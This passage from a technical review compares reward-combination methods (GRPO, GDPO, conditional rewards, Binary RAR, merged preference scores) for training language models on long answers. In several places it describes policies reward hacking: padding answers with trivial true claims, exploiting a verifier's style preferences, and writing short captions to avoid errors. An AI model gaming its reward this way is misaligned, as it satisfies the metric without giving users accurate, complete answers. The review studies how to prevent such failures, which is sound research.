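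A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / group standard deviation of r_k

It then adds the results, with a weight for each reward:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Finally, it normalizes over the batch, meaning all the answers to all the questions in one training step:

final advantage = (A − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant, as in GRPO. The last step stops the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Every group in the batch has the same divisor, so the difference between the two groups in the table survives. Without this step, some of NVIDIA's training runs failed to converge.

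GDPO also gives more credit for a reward that few answers earn. Suppose one of four answers earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and the last earns neither. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives each of the first three answers +0.58. Before batch normalization, GDPO gives +0.73 to the answer that earned the rarer reward and +0.42 to the other two.

GDPO still reduces several scores to one number. Within a group, dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them is the same as adding the raw rewards, each weighted by the inverse of its standard deviation. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls GDPO a form of implicit weighting, which means conflicting preferences can interfere with each other.

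In one example from NVIDIA's GDPO paper, three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the two rewards are exact opposites and their normalized values cancel, but the paper states that the advantages are not zero. The paper also counts how many distinct advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more. This shows that GDPO makes finer distinctions, but not that they are correct.

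### Equal influence and near-cancellation

Here are the first two steps of GDPO applied to answers A to D, with equal weights.

| Answer | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.342 | −1.265 | +0.077 |
| B | +0.447 | −0.632 | −0.185 |
| C | −0.447 | +0.632 | +0.185 |
| D | −1.342 | +1.265 | −0.077 |

The two attributes now have equal influence, but they rank the answers in opposite orders, so their normalized scores nearly cancel when added. Their correlation is −0.99, which gives the totals a variance of about 0.02, compared with 2 for two uncorrelated normalized rewards.

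A developer who values factuality and completeness equally may want near-zero advantages here, because there is little reason to prefer A to D. But the ranking now depends on tiny differences. If the factuality model had given B 0.83 instead of 0.80, a change of about one claim in 33, B would have moved from last place to second.

Batch normalization can then shrink or enlarge the remaining totals. If the rewards are unrelated on most questions in the batch, the batch standard deviation is about 1.4, and the totals for these four answers shrink to about ±0.05 and ±0.13. If the rewards conflict this strongly on most questions, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the totals grow to about ±0.54 and ±1.31. In the second case, small and possibly accidental differences would produce full-size updates.

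*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary GRPO. When rewards conflict, the variance of their sum falls, so GRPO divides by a smaller number and the advantages grow. CorrGRPO keeps the raw sum but divides it by a number based only on the correlations between rewards. With answers A to D, completeness would still determine the order, and D would get an advantage of about +55. The method is better suited to rewards like those in the paper's coding test, which all lie between 0 and 1.

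### Results on tool calling, mathematics and code

In the tool-calling experiment, a model had to call the right functions with the right arguments and write the call in a fixed format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct and averaged five runs of each method.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
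|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

A simpler change is to drop the division by the standard deviation, which separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained that way never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A more specific cause may be the difference in scale between the rewards. Suppose four answers are equally correct and only one has the right format. Without the division, that answer's advantage is 0.75. If instead one answer scores 3 for correctness and the other three score −3, the best answer's advantage is 4.5. GRPO's division makes both advantages 1.73, so questions on which only the format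 varies carry as much weight in training as those on which correctness varies.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same task with a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO again scored higher than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters (33.82% against 32.55%) but lower at 3 billion (35.58% against 36.27%), so its advantage at the larger size is doubtful.

The mathematics experiment paired a reward for a correct answer with one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Each reward was either 0 or 1. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks.

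| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 54.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO for every model, but it was clearly more accurate only for the smallest. For the other two models, GDPO was more accurate on five of the ten benchmark comparisons, less accurate on four and equally accurate on one. The accuracy results therefore don't support the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO.

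Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code that passes tests within a length limit. The average pass rate over four benchmarks was 60.9% with GRPO and 63.4% with GDPO. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GRPO's pass rate rose to 61.9% and GDPO's fell to 62.0%, though GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and stayed within the limit more often than GRPO's. GDPO's pass rate may have fallen because it gives each reward equal influence, so adding another reward reduced the tests' share of the total from half to a third.

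Hu and colleagues compared the methods on coding with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO had average pass rates within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO was about 2% more accurate on average on questions about images.

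### Paying one reward only when another is met

Developers usually use weights to set priorities among rewards, but lowering the weight of an easy reward may change very little. In the mathematics experiment, both methods reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. Liu and colleagues then tried lower weights for length on the 7-billion-parameter model, and halving the weight barely changed how many answers broke the length limit.

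If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward varies, and GRPO cancels its weight when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0 and 0.25 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. GDPO avoids this by applying the weights after normalizing within the group. Even then, a policy can keep collecting an easy reward with a small weight if doing so barely reduces its other rewards.

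A conditional reward changes what earns the payment. The easy reward counts only if the harder one reaches a threshold t, and is 0 otherwise:

conditional reward = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, otherwise 0

In this case, the policy earned the length reward only when its answer was also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing.

| Length reward | Weight | Accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: GRPO | GDPO |
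|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paid | 1 | 68.3% | 68.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Always paid | 0.5 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Always paid | 0.25 | 68.8% | 69.3% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Only if correct | 1 | 68.3% | 70.4% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| Only if correct | 0.5 | 70.4% | 70.8% | 17.1% | 12.3% |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 70.6% | 71.2% | 20.2% | 13.8% |

With the condition in place, lowering the weight steadily loosened the length limit, as intended. At a weight of 0.25, the condition led to more long answers but raised accuracy by nearly two points with either method, about three times the gain from switching from GRPO to GDPO.

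A developer could likewise reward completeness only when factual precision reaches a threshold, but if raw completeness scores are negative, this rule can favor answers that fail the factuality test. With a threshold of 0.75, answers C and D fail and their completeness rewards become 0, which is higher than the −8 and −4 that A and B receive. Adding 8 to every completeness score before applying the threshold gives A, B, C and D rewards of 0, 4, 0 and 0, so B ranks highest. A fixed threshold also means that a long answer can lose its whole completeness reward over a single claim.

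The factuality penalty can also depend on task performance. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which trains a medical model, phases in the penalty only after the model performs well enough on the medical task. This reduces the incentive to avoid errors by saying little. It doesn't by itself stop a policy from lowering its error rate by adding true but unimportant statements, which the paper identifies as a form of reward hacking.

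*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from failed training runs, recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, rather than giving all rewards equal influence. It describes four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that kept correctness dominant. The plain version, with five rewards, failed because the signal for correctness was diluted. These are brief notes on one team's runs, and one of the four also ran out of memory, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

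### Noise in a reward that hardly varies

He and colleagues object more generally that once a policy has mastered one attribute, its answers differ on that score only by chance, but GDPO still scales those differences to the same size as real ones. In their example, one of four answers is truly better on one reward, which gives it +1.73 after normalization. The other reward varies only by noise of 0.05 in either direction, but normalization turns this into −1.41 for the good answer and +1.41 for a worse one. Training then favors the worse answer, because its total is 0.84 and the good answer's is 0.32.

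In GDPO, the result in *RAGEN-2* about dividing by a small standard deviation applies to each reward separately. Ordinary GRPO carries this risk only when the total reward barely varies, but GDPO carries it whenever any single reward barely varies. This could happen often on long answers. For example, if a strong policy almost never goes off topic, small fluctuations in the relevance model's scores would have as much influence as real differences in factuality.

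He and colleagues address this problem by weighting each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, both measured over the whole batch. Adding this weighting to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 point for the larger one. The method is less well suited to a completeness model trained on comparisons, because that model's scores have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to all of them would change the mean and therefore the weight.

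### Fixed reference statistics

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, measure each reward's mean and spread once and then leave them alone. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting policy for Alibaba's medical question-answering model writes a large number of answers to validation questions. For each reward, the developers record the mean μ and standard deviation σ over those answers. Throughout training, the code replaces a raw score r with

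(r − μ) / σ, limited to the range from −5 to 5

Wu and colleagues had used fixed constants in the same way, but only for completeness, and calculated them from the reward model's training data.

Normalizing with fixed statistics puts different scores on a common scale without exaggerating near-ties. Suppose factuality had a standard deviation of 0.15 across the starting policy's answers, and four new answers score 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89. GDPO turns these scores into +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by 0.15 instead leaves each only about 0.03 from the mean, so another reward can easily outweigh the difference.

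Dividing by the reference spread has drawbacks. The spread includes differences between questions, so a reward that varies mostly from one question to another will have little influence within a group. The statistics also become outdated as the policy changes. Xu and colleagues then pass the combined reward to GRPO, which divides it again, this time by the group's standard deviation, so totals of 0 and 1 still produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2.

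Xu and colleagues compare two ways of adjusting the weights on top of the fixed normalization, but don't test the normalization by itself. The equal version continually adjusts the weights so that every reward contributes equally to the average total. It caused large oscillations, and some rarely triggered behaviors collapsed. The adaptive version gives more weight to rewards that are below target or signal risk, and less to those that duplicate one another. In a blind comparison on 100 hard medical questions, senior physicians preferred the adaptive version 32 times, the equal version 15 times and neither 53 times. The adaptive version made 9 severe errors and the equal version made 21.

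This is weaker evidence against GDPO than it may seem, because GDPO equalizes how much rewards vary, not their averages. Equalizing averages is also awkward after this normalization. Each reward's average and the total both start near zero, so the reward's share of the total can swing wildly.

### Tests closer to long text

Detailed image captions resemble long answers more closely than tool calls do, because a caption can be false, incomplete or padded. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained captioning models at Apple with three rewards, each between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something a person could point to in the image. Recall is the share of a reference caption's statements that the new caption covers. The third reward is a language model's score for the quality of the writing.

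The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model with equal weights. DCScore measures correctness and coverage, CaptionQA measures how well questions can be answered from the caption alone, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Rewards normalized separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
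| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Normalized separately, no recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |

When the rewards were added first, the model ended up worse than with no training at all. The gap on CapArena is far too large to be noise in the judging, though the paper reports no repeated training runs. All three rewards had the same nominal range, so matching ranges evidently doesn't guarantee a good balance. The captions also became shorter, which would fit with the model avoiding errors by leaving things out.

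Recall contributed little to the benchmark scores despite its equal weight, so rewards that influence the updates equally can still differ in their effect on quality. Ye and colleagues also gave the writing reward only when a caption was between half and twice as long as the reference. Without any length rule, captions shrank to 81 tokens and DCScore fell to 39.0, below the untrained model's score. An upper limit alone didn't help, because the policy still avoided mistakes by writing short captions.

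Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, provide the closest comparison on open-ended text. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts, each with three to five criteria written for it. A larger Qwen model scored each answer on each criterion during training and also graded the final models.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
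| GRPO | 63.85 | 33.08 | 60.16 | 61.98 | 54.77 |
| GDPO | 67.63 | 32.97 | 60.31 | 61.57 | 55.62 |

GDPO's lead of 0.85 points comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. On the other three benchmarks, the methods are within half a point of each other. A variant that omits the division by the standard deviation averaged 52.87, which again suggests that dropping that step is a poor fix. The criteria changed from prompt to prompt and came from one judge, so the test provides little evidence about combining three reward models with different units. No published experiment appears to compare GDPO with GRPO on separate factuality, relevance and completeness scores for long answers.

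The way the judge scored answers affected results more than the way the code combined the scores. Shen and colleagues propose a method that compares every pair of answers on each criterion. It averaged 63.02 with these comparisons and 57.86 when they built the same reward from scores given to each answer separately. The difference is about six times GDPO's lead over GRPO.

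## Reward designs that return a single score

A developer who trains on one score doesn't need to rescale or weight several. The best results for this approach come from Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives an answer 1 if a check finds no factual error in it and 0 otherwise. In the original experiments, it reduced unsupported claims more than a graded factuality reward did and harmed general helpfulness less. A later test by another group found almost no difference between the binary and graded rewards. Other designs judge several attributes but merge them into one preference, and their developers haven't compared them with separate scores.

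### All or nothing for factual errors

Chen and colleagues introduced Binary RAR in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The reward has four steps:

1. Before training, a program searches Google with a reference answer to each prompt and saves up to 10 web pages. Prompts with fewer than three pages are dropped.
2. During training, the program picks the eight passages from those pages that best match the policy's answer.
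3. Qwen3-32B, acting as the verifier, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages in a single pass.
4. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions, so it doesn't penalize an invented detail that the passages don't cover. But an answer with even one contradiction gets no reward. Checking the answer in one pass made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

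Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt. They compared Binary RAR with two other single scores: a judge's rating of overall quality and the share of supported claims, as measured by VeriScore. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Reward | Unsupported claims: biographies | Unsupported claims: WildHallucinations | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
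|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

WildHallucinations covers real people, places and things, many of them obscure. The ten skill tests include AlpacaEval and tests of mathematics, code and instruction following.

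The overall-quality reward made long answers less factual, so a single score doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Binary RAR and VeriScore were almost tied on WildHallucinations, but Binary RAR was about 6 points better on biographies. With Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR led by more, about 4 points on WildHallucinations and 15 on biographies. VeriScore lowered that model's AlpacaEval score by 3.3 points, instead of 12.5.

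The runs differed in length, which complicates the comparison. Chen and colleagues stopped a run when the score on any of the ten skill tests fell by more than 10%, so they used the same tests to measure whether the model kept its skills and to determine when to end training. The VeriScore run ended after 1,000 steps, while the others typically ran for 2,000. With more training, the VeriScore model might have made even fewer unsupported claims, but it would probably also have become even less helpful.

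The VeriScore baseline also lacked a relevance reward, as far as the paper describes it, though the Meta team's results had shown the need for one. Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a binary factuality score can beat a graded one, but not that a single score beats a good combination of scores.

### Shorter answers with about as many correct claims

Training with binary RAR made Qwen3-8B's biographies much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, but their win rate, unadjusted for length, went only from 59.4% to 59.3%.

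The policy learned to abstain on short questions it was likely to get wrong. It declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, about the same as the original model's 20.2%, so the training had not erased its factual knowledge.

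### Why a coarse score can resist noise and padding

Suppose an answer makes eight claims, six supported and two contradicted. A graded reward gives it 0.75. Adding four obvious truths raises the reward to 10/12, or 0.83, without fixing either error. The binary reward stays at 0 however many true claims are added. Chen and colleagues found that the policy trained on VeriScore drifted toward true but irrelevant statements and vague generalities.

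A binary score also removes some noise. If the saved pages have nothing to do with the question, the verifier finds no contradictions, every answer gets 1, and GRPO makes no update from the reward. VeriScore might give two of those answers 0.10 and 0.15 because of chance matches in wording, and GRPO would magnify that difference.

But a coarse reward isn't sufficient by itself. When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5, training still reduced helpfulness. Padding can still lift an answer that is just below such a threshold. An answer with 4 of 9 claims supported fails, but adding two obvious truths makes it 6 of 11, which passes. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction encouraged less relevant statements, and having the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10 let the policy exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles.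 The benefit seems to come from judging the whole answer and tolerating no detected errors.

Chen and colleagues also show mathematically, in the 2026 version of the paper, that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. The reason is visible in the standard solution for training with a KL penalty:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(reward / β)

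All error-free answers have a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which leaves their relative odds unchanged. When β is 0.001, that factor is e^1000 times the factor for a flawed answer. The ideal result is the original model with its flawed answers filtered out.

Giving every fully supported answer the same score can't fully explain Binary RAR's advantage, because a reward for precision alone does that too. It also doesn't preserve answer length. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write 5 claims or 30, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of avoiding a contradiction. The short answer passes 77% of the time and the long one 21%, so about 78% of the answers that pass are short.

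### What a binary score leaves out

An answer with one error and an answer with ten both get 0. If all eight answers to a prompt contain an error, the reward gives GRPO no training signal, even if one answer is nearly perfect. At the same 95% rate, this would happen on about 14% of prompts with 30-claim answers and about 69% with 60-claim answers. So the approach becomes less efficient as answers get longer, unless the policy rarely makes mistakes. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead bases rewards on small useful facts to provide a denser signal, and reports higher factual recall and faithfulness.

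Binary RAR also has no term for completeness. The verifier's instructions include the sentence "Omitting information is not a factual error", and an answer of "I don't know" receives the full reward. Only the KL penalty discourages nearly empty answers. In one test, a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. The test was presumably on Qwen3-4B, since the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 successfully.

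The number of correct claims in biographies stayed stable, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the policy kept the important facts. Wang and colleagues tested a stricter, all-or-nothing grounding reward. It reduced checklist coverage, which shows that this kind of score can make answers less complete.

### A later test on five models

Luo and colleagues tested Binary RAR alongside the Meta team's reward. Their version of the Meta reward includes the detail and relevance terms, so the test comes closer to comparing one score with several.

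| Model | Precision: untrained | Meta reward | Binary RAR | Recall: untrained | Meta reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | 63.2% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 80.7% |

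Averaged over the five models, the two rewards differ by less than 0.2 points on both measures. Binary RAR's largest lead in precision, 2.4 points on Qwen3-8B, comes almost entirely from one benchmark, Factory, where its recall is 11 points lower.

The large gains from the original study also disappeared. Chen and colleagues had raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in Luo and colleagues' later test it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two groups checked claims differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Luo and colleagues don't report the KL weight or number of training steps for either baseline, and may have tuned the baselines less carefully than their own method.

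The Llama results are also hard to attribute to the rewards. Recall rose by 11 to 13 points with Binary RAR, which doesn't reward detail, and by about as much with the Meta reward, which can reward it, so a high weight on detail is a less likely explanation for the earlier Llama results. Luo and colleagues first trained the Llama models to reason before answering. If the figures for the untrained models were measured before that shared step, the step may have produced much of the gain. The test gives little reason to prefer either reward, because neither had a clear effect of its own.

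### Several attributes in one preference score

A single score can also cover several attributes if the labels used to train it take them into account. The labeler decides how much each attribute matters for each question, whereas a weighted sum of separate scores applies the same weights to every question. A missing detail may matter more in medical advice than in a restaurant description, and a preference label can reflect that. However, a developer who later wants shorter or more complete answers has to relabel the data instead of changing a weight.

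Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGenAlign*, built such a dataset for tasks in which a model works from supplied text. They defined four metrics:

- **Hallucination:** whether the answer stays within the supplied text, even where that text conflicts with what the model learned in training.
- **Comprehensiveness:** whether it uses all the relevant information and addresses every part of the request.
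- **Verbosity:** whether it is concise and to the point.
- **Attribution:** whether it cites its sources. This applies only to question answering.

The 33,000 training pairs are split equally among answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarizing BBC articles. For each prompt, two models chosen at random from a pool of 12 each wrote an answer. OpenAI's o3 compared the answers on each metric and then chose an overall winner, with instructions to give more weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness. The final label was the majority of three such judgments. On 300 pairs, this label matched the majority of three human annotators 81% of the time.

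A reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted o3's choice of overall winner with 85.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested. If the new model's errors are independent of o3's disagreements with people, it would agree with people about 72% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then used it to train two Llama policies with PPO. The table shows how often o3 preferred each trained policy's answers to those of the original policy.

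| Policy | OpenGenAlign reward model | Best existing reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 81.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 71.9% |

This is good evidence that a merged score can train a policy when its labels suit the task. But o3 applied the same criteria in both labeling and evaluation. The paper also doesn't report the gain on each metric, so the policies might have become more comprehensive without becoming more factual. In addition, the long texts are mainly the inputs, since the question-answering task calls for only a few sentences.

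Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between having o3 judge the metrics separately and having it judge them all in one prompt. They compared ways of labeling and didn't train separate reward models, so the result doesn't show which design trains a better policy.

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) instead used fixed rules to combine attributes into preference pairs. They took questions and retrieved documents from an existing dataset, had several models answer the questions, and used DeepSeek-V3 to label each answer for relevance, factuality and appropriate refusal. If the documents contained an answer, the preferred response had to be both relevant and factual, and the rejected one failed at least one of these criteria. If the documents didn't contain an answer, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was an attempt to answer. These refusal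 pairs made up a tenth of the total.

The RAGferee reward models were trained on only 4,000 pairs and beat much larger ones on ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs. The table compares the best of them, which has 24 billion parameters, to the best general-purpose reward model in the paper, a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork.

| Quality tested | Skywork | RAGferee |
|---|---|---|
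| Refusing when there is no answer | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Answering when there is one | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Concision, questions | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| Concision, summaries | 49.6% | 57.0% |
| Overall | 59.7% | 75.2% |

None of the rules for choosing pairs compared a complete answer with an incomplete one, and completeness was the only quality that didn't improve overall. Concision improved without its own label, so attributes can sometimes benefit indirectly, but a merged score won't reliably cover an attribute that wasn't used to choose the pairs.

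On another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, the RAGferee model scored 61.5% and Skywork's scored 74.1%. Coman and colleagues argue that this benchmark mostly measures general preferences, since removing the documents lowered the general-purpose models' accuracy by only about 4 points. They didn't train a policy with any of their reward models or compare merged scores with separate ones.

### How well reward models judge long answers

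Both approaches depend on reward models that can judge long text. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 such models on question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Models had to pick the correct answer from two in reasoning and the best answer from four in the other areas, where guessing would score 25%.

A Skywork classifier with only 3 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 74.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4%, though both date from 2025 and newer judges may do better. Results varied widely by task. The Skywork model scored 87.5% on question answering, where most others scored between 50% and 61%, but only 57.3% on answers from retrieved documents.

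Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models are significantly worse at judging long text than general text, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. The models score far lower than on the original RewardBench, but that test is easier because models choose between only two answers. Compared with RewardBench 2, which also has models choose among several answers, the listed models score only about 1.5 points lower on average. Except in reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the labels, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. *StoryAlign* (2026) used human-verified preferences between stories, and the best existing reward model chose correctly 66.3% of the time.

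How the model judged the answers mattered more. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 74.6% when it chose among the answers to 53.1% when it rated each one separately. Many of these errors were ties, which the benchmark counts as wrong. A tie provides no training signal, but it does less harm than confidently ranking a worse answer higher.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether reward models detect errors in different parts of an answer. They generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted one false or harmful statement per 1,000 tokens. The better version of each answer had an acceptable statement in the same place. GPT-4o became less accurate as answers grew longer and missed more errors in the middle than at either end. A Skywork classifier handled long answers well but was better at detecting errors near the end.

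These patterns may not hold generally, since only two models were tested, but they favor checking facts in small pieces. A claim-by-claim procedure such as VeriScore checks the middle of an answer as closely as the end. An overall reward model has to find errors in the full text. So does Binary RAR's verifier, though it can also compare the answer with documents. Checking in pieces doesn't help completeness in the same way, because you have to read the whole answer to tell what is missing.

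Reward models may not need long training examples. Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each. Classifiers performed about equally well whichever group they were trained on, but models that write out their judgments did better after training on longer answers.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

If the code adds up the component rewards and gives the total at the end of the answer, the policy receives one number under either design. The remaining question is whether judging attributes separately produces a better number. OpenGenAlign's labeling procedure would suit a test of this, because o3 judges each metric and the overall winner on the same pairs. A fair comparison would keep the following the same:

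- **Labels and reward models.** One set of reward models would learn the separate metrics and another would learn the overall winner, all from the same pairs and the same starting model. Averaging several models can reduce noise, so four metric models should face an average of four overall models.
- **Weights.** The metric weights should come from the overall preferences in the training data, so that neither design has extra information about what the labelers value.
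- **Timing and strength.** Both designs should give one reward per answer, with the same average variance within a question. Otherwise, a difference in density or in the relative strength of the KL penalty could decide the result.
- **Training effort.** Both need the same starting policy, prompts, evidence, number of steps and tuning budget, with several random seeds.
- **Evaluation.** People and judges that played no part in training should rate factuality, relevance, completeness and overall quality, and compare answers of similar length.

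A further pair of runs could then repeat the comparison with rewards after each sentence, to test whether the result depends on density.
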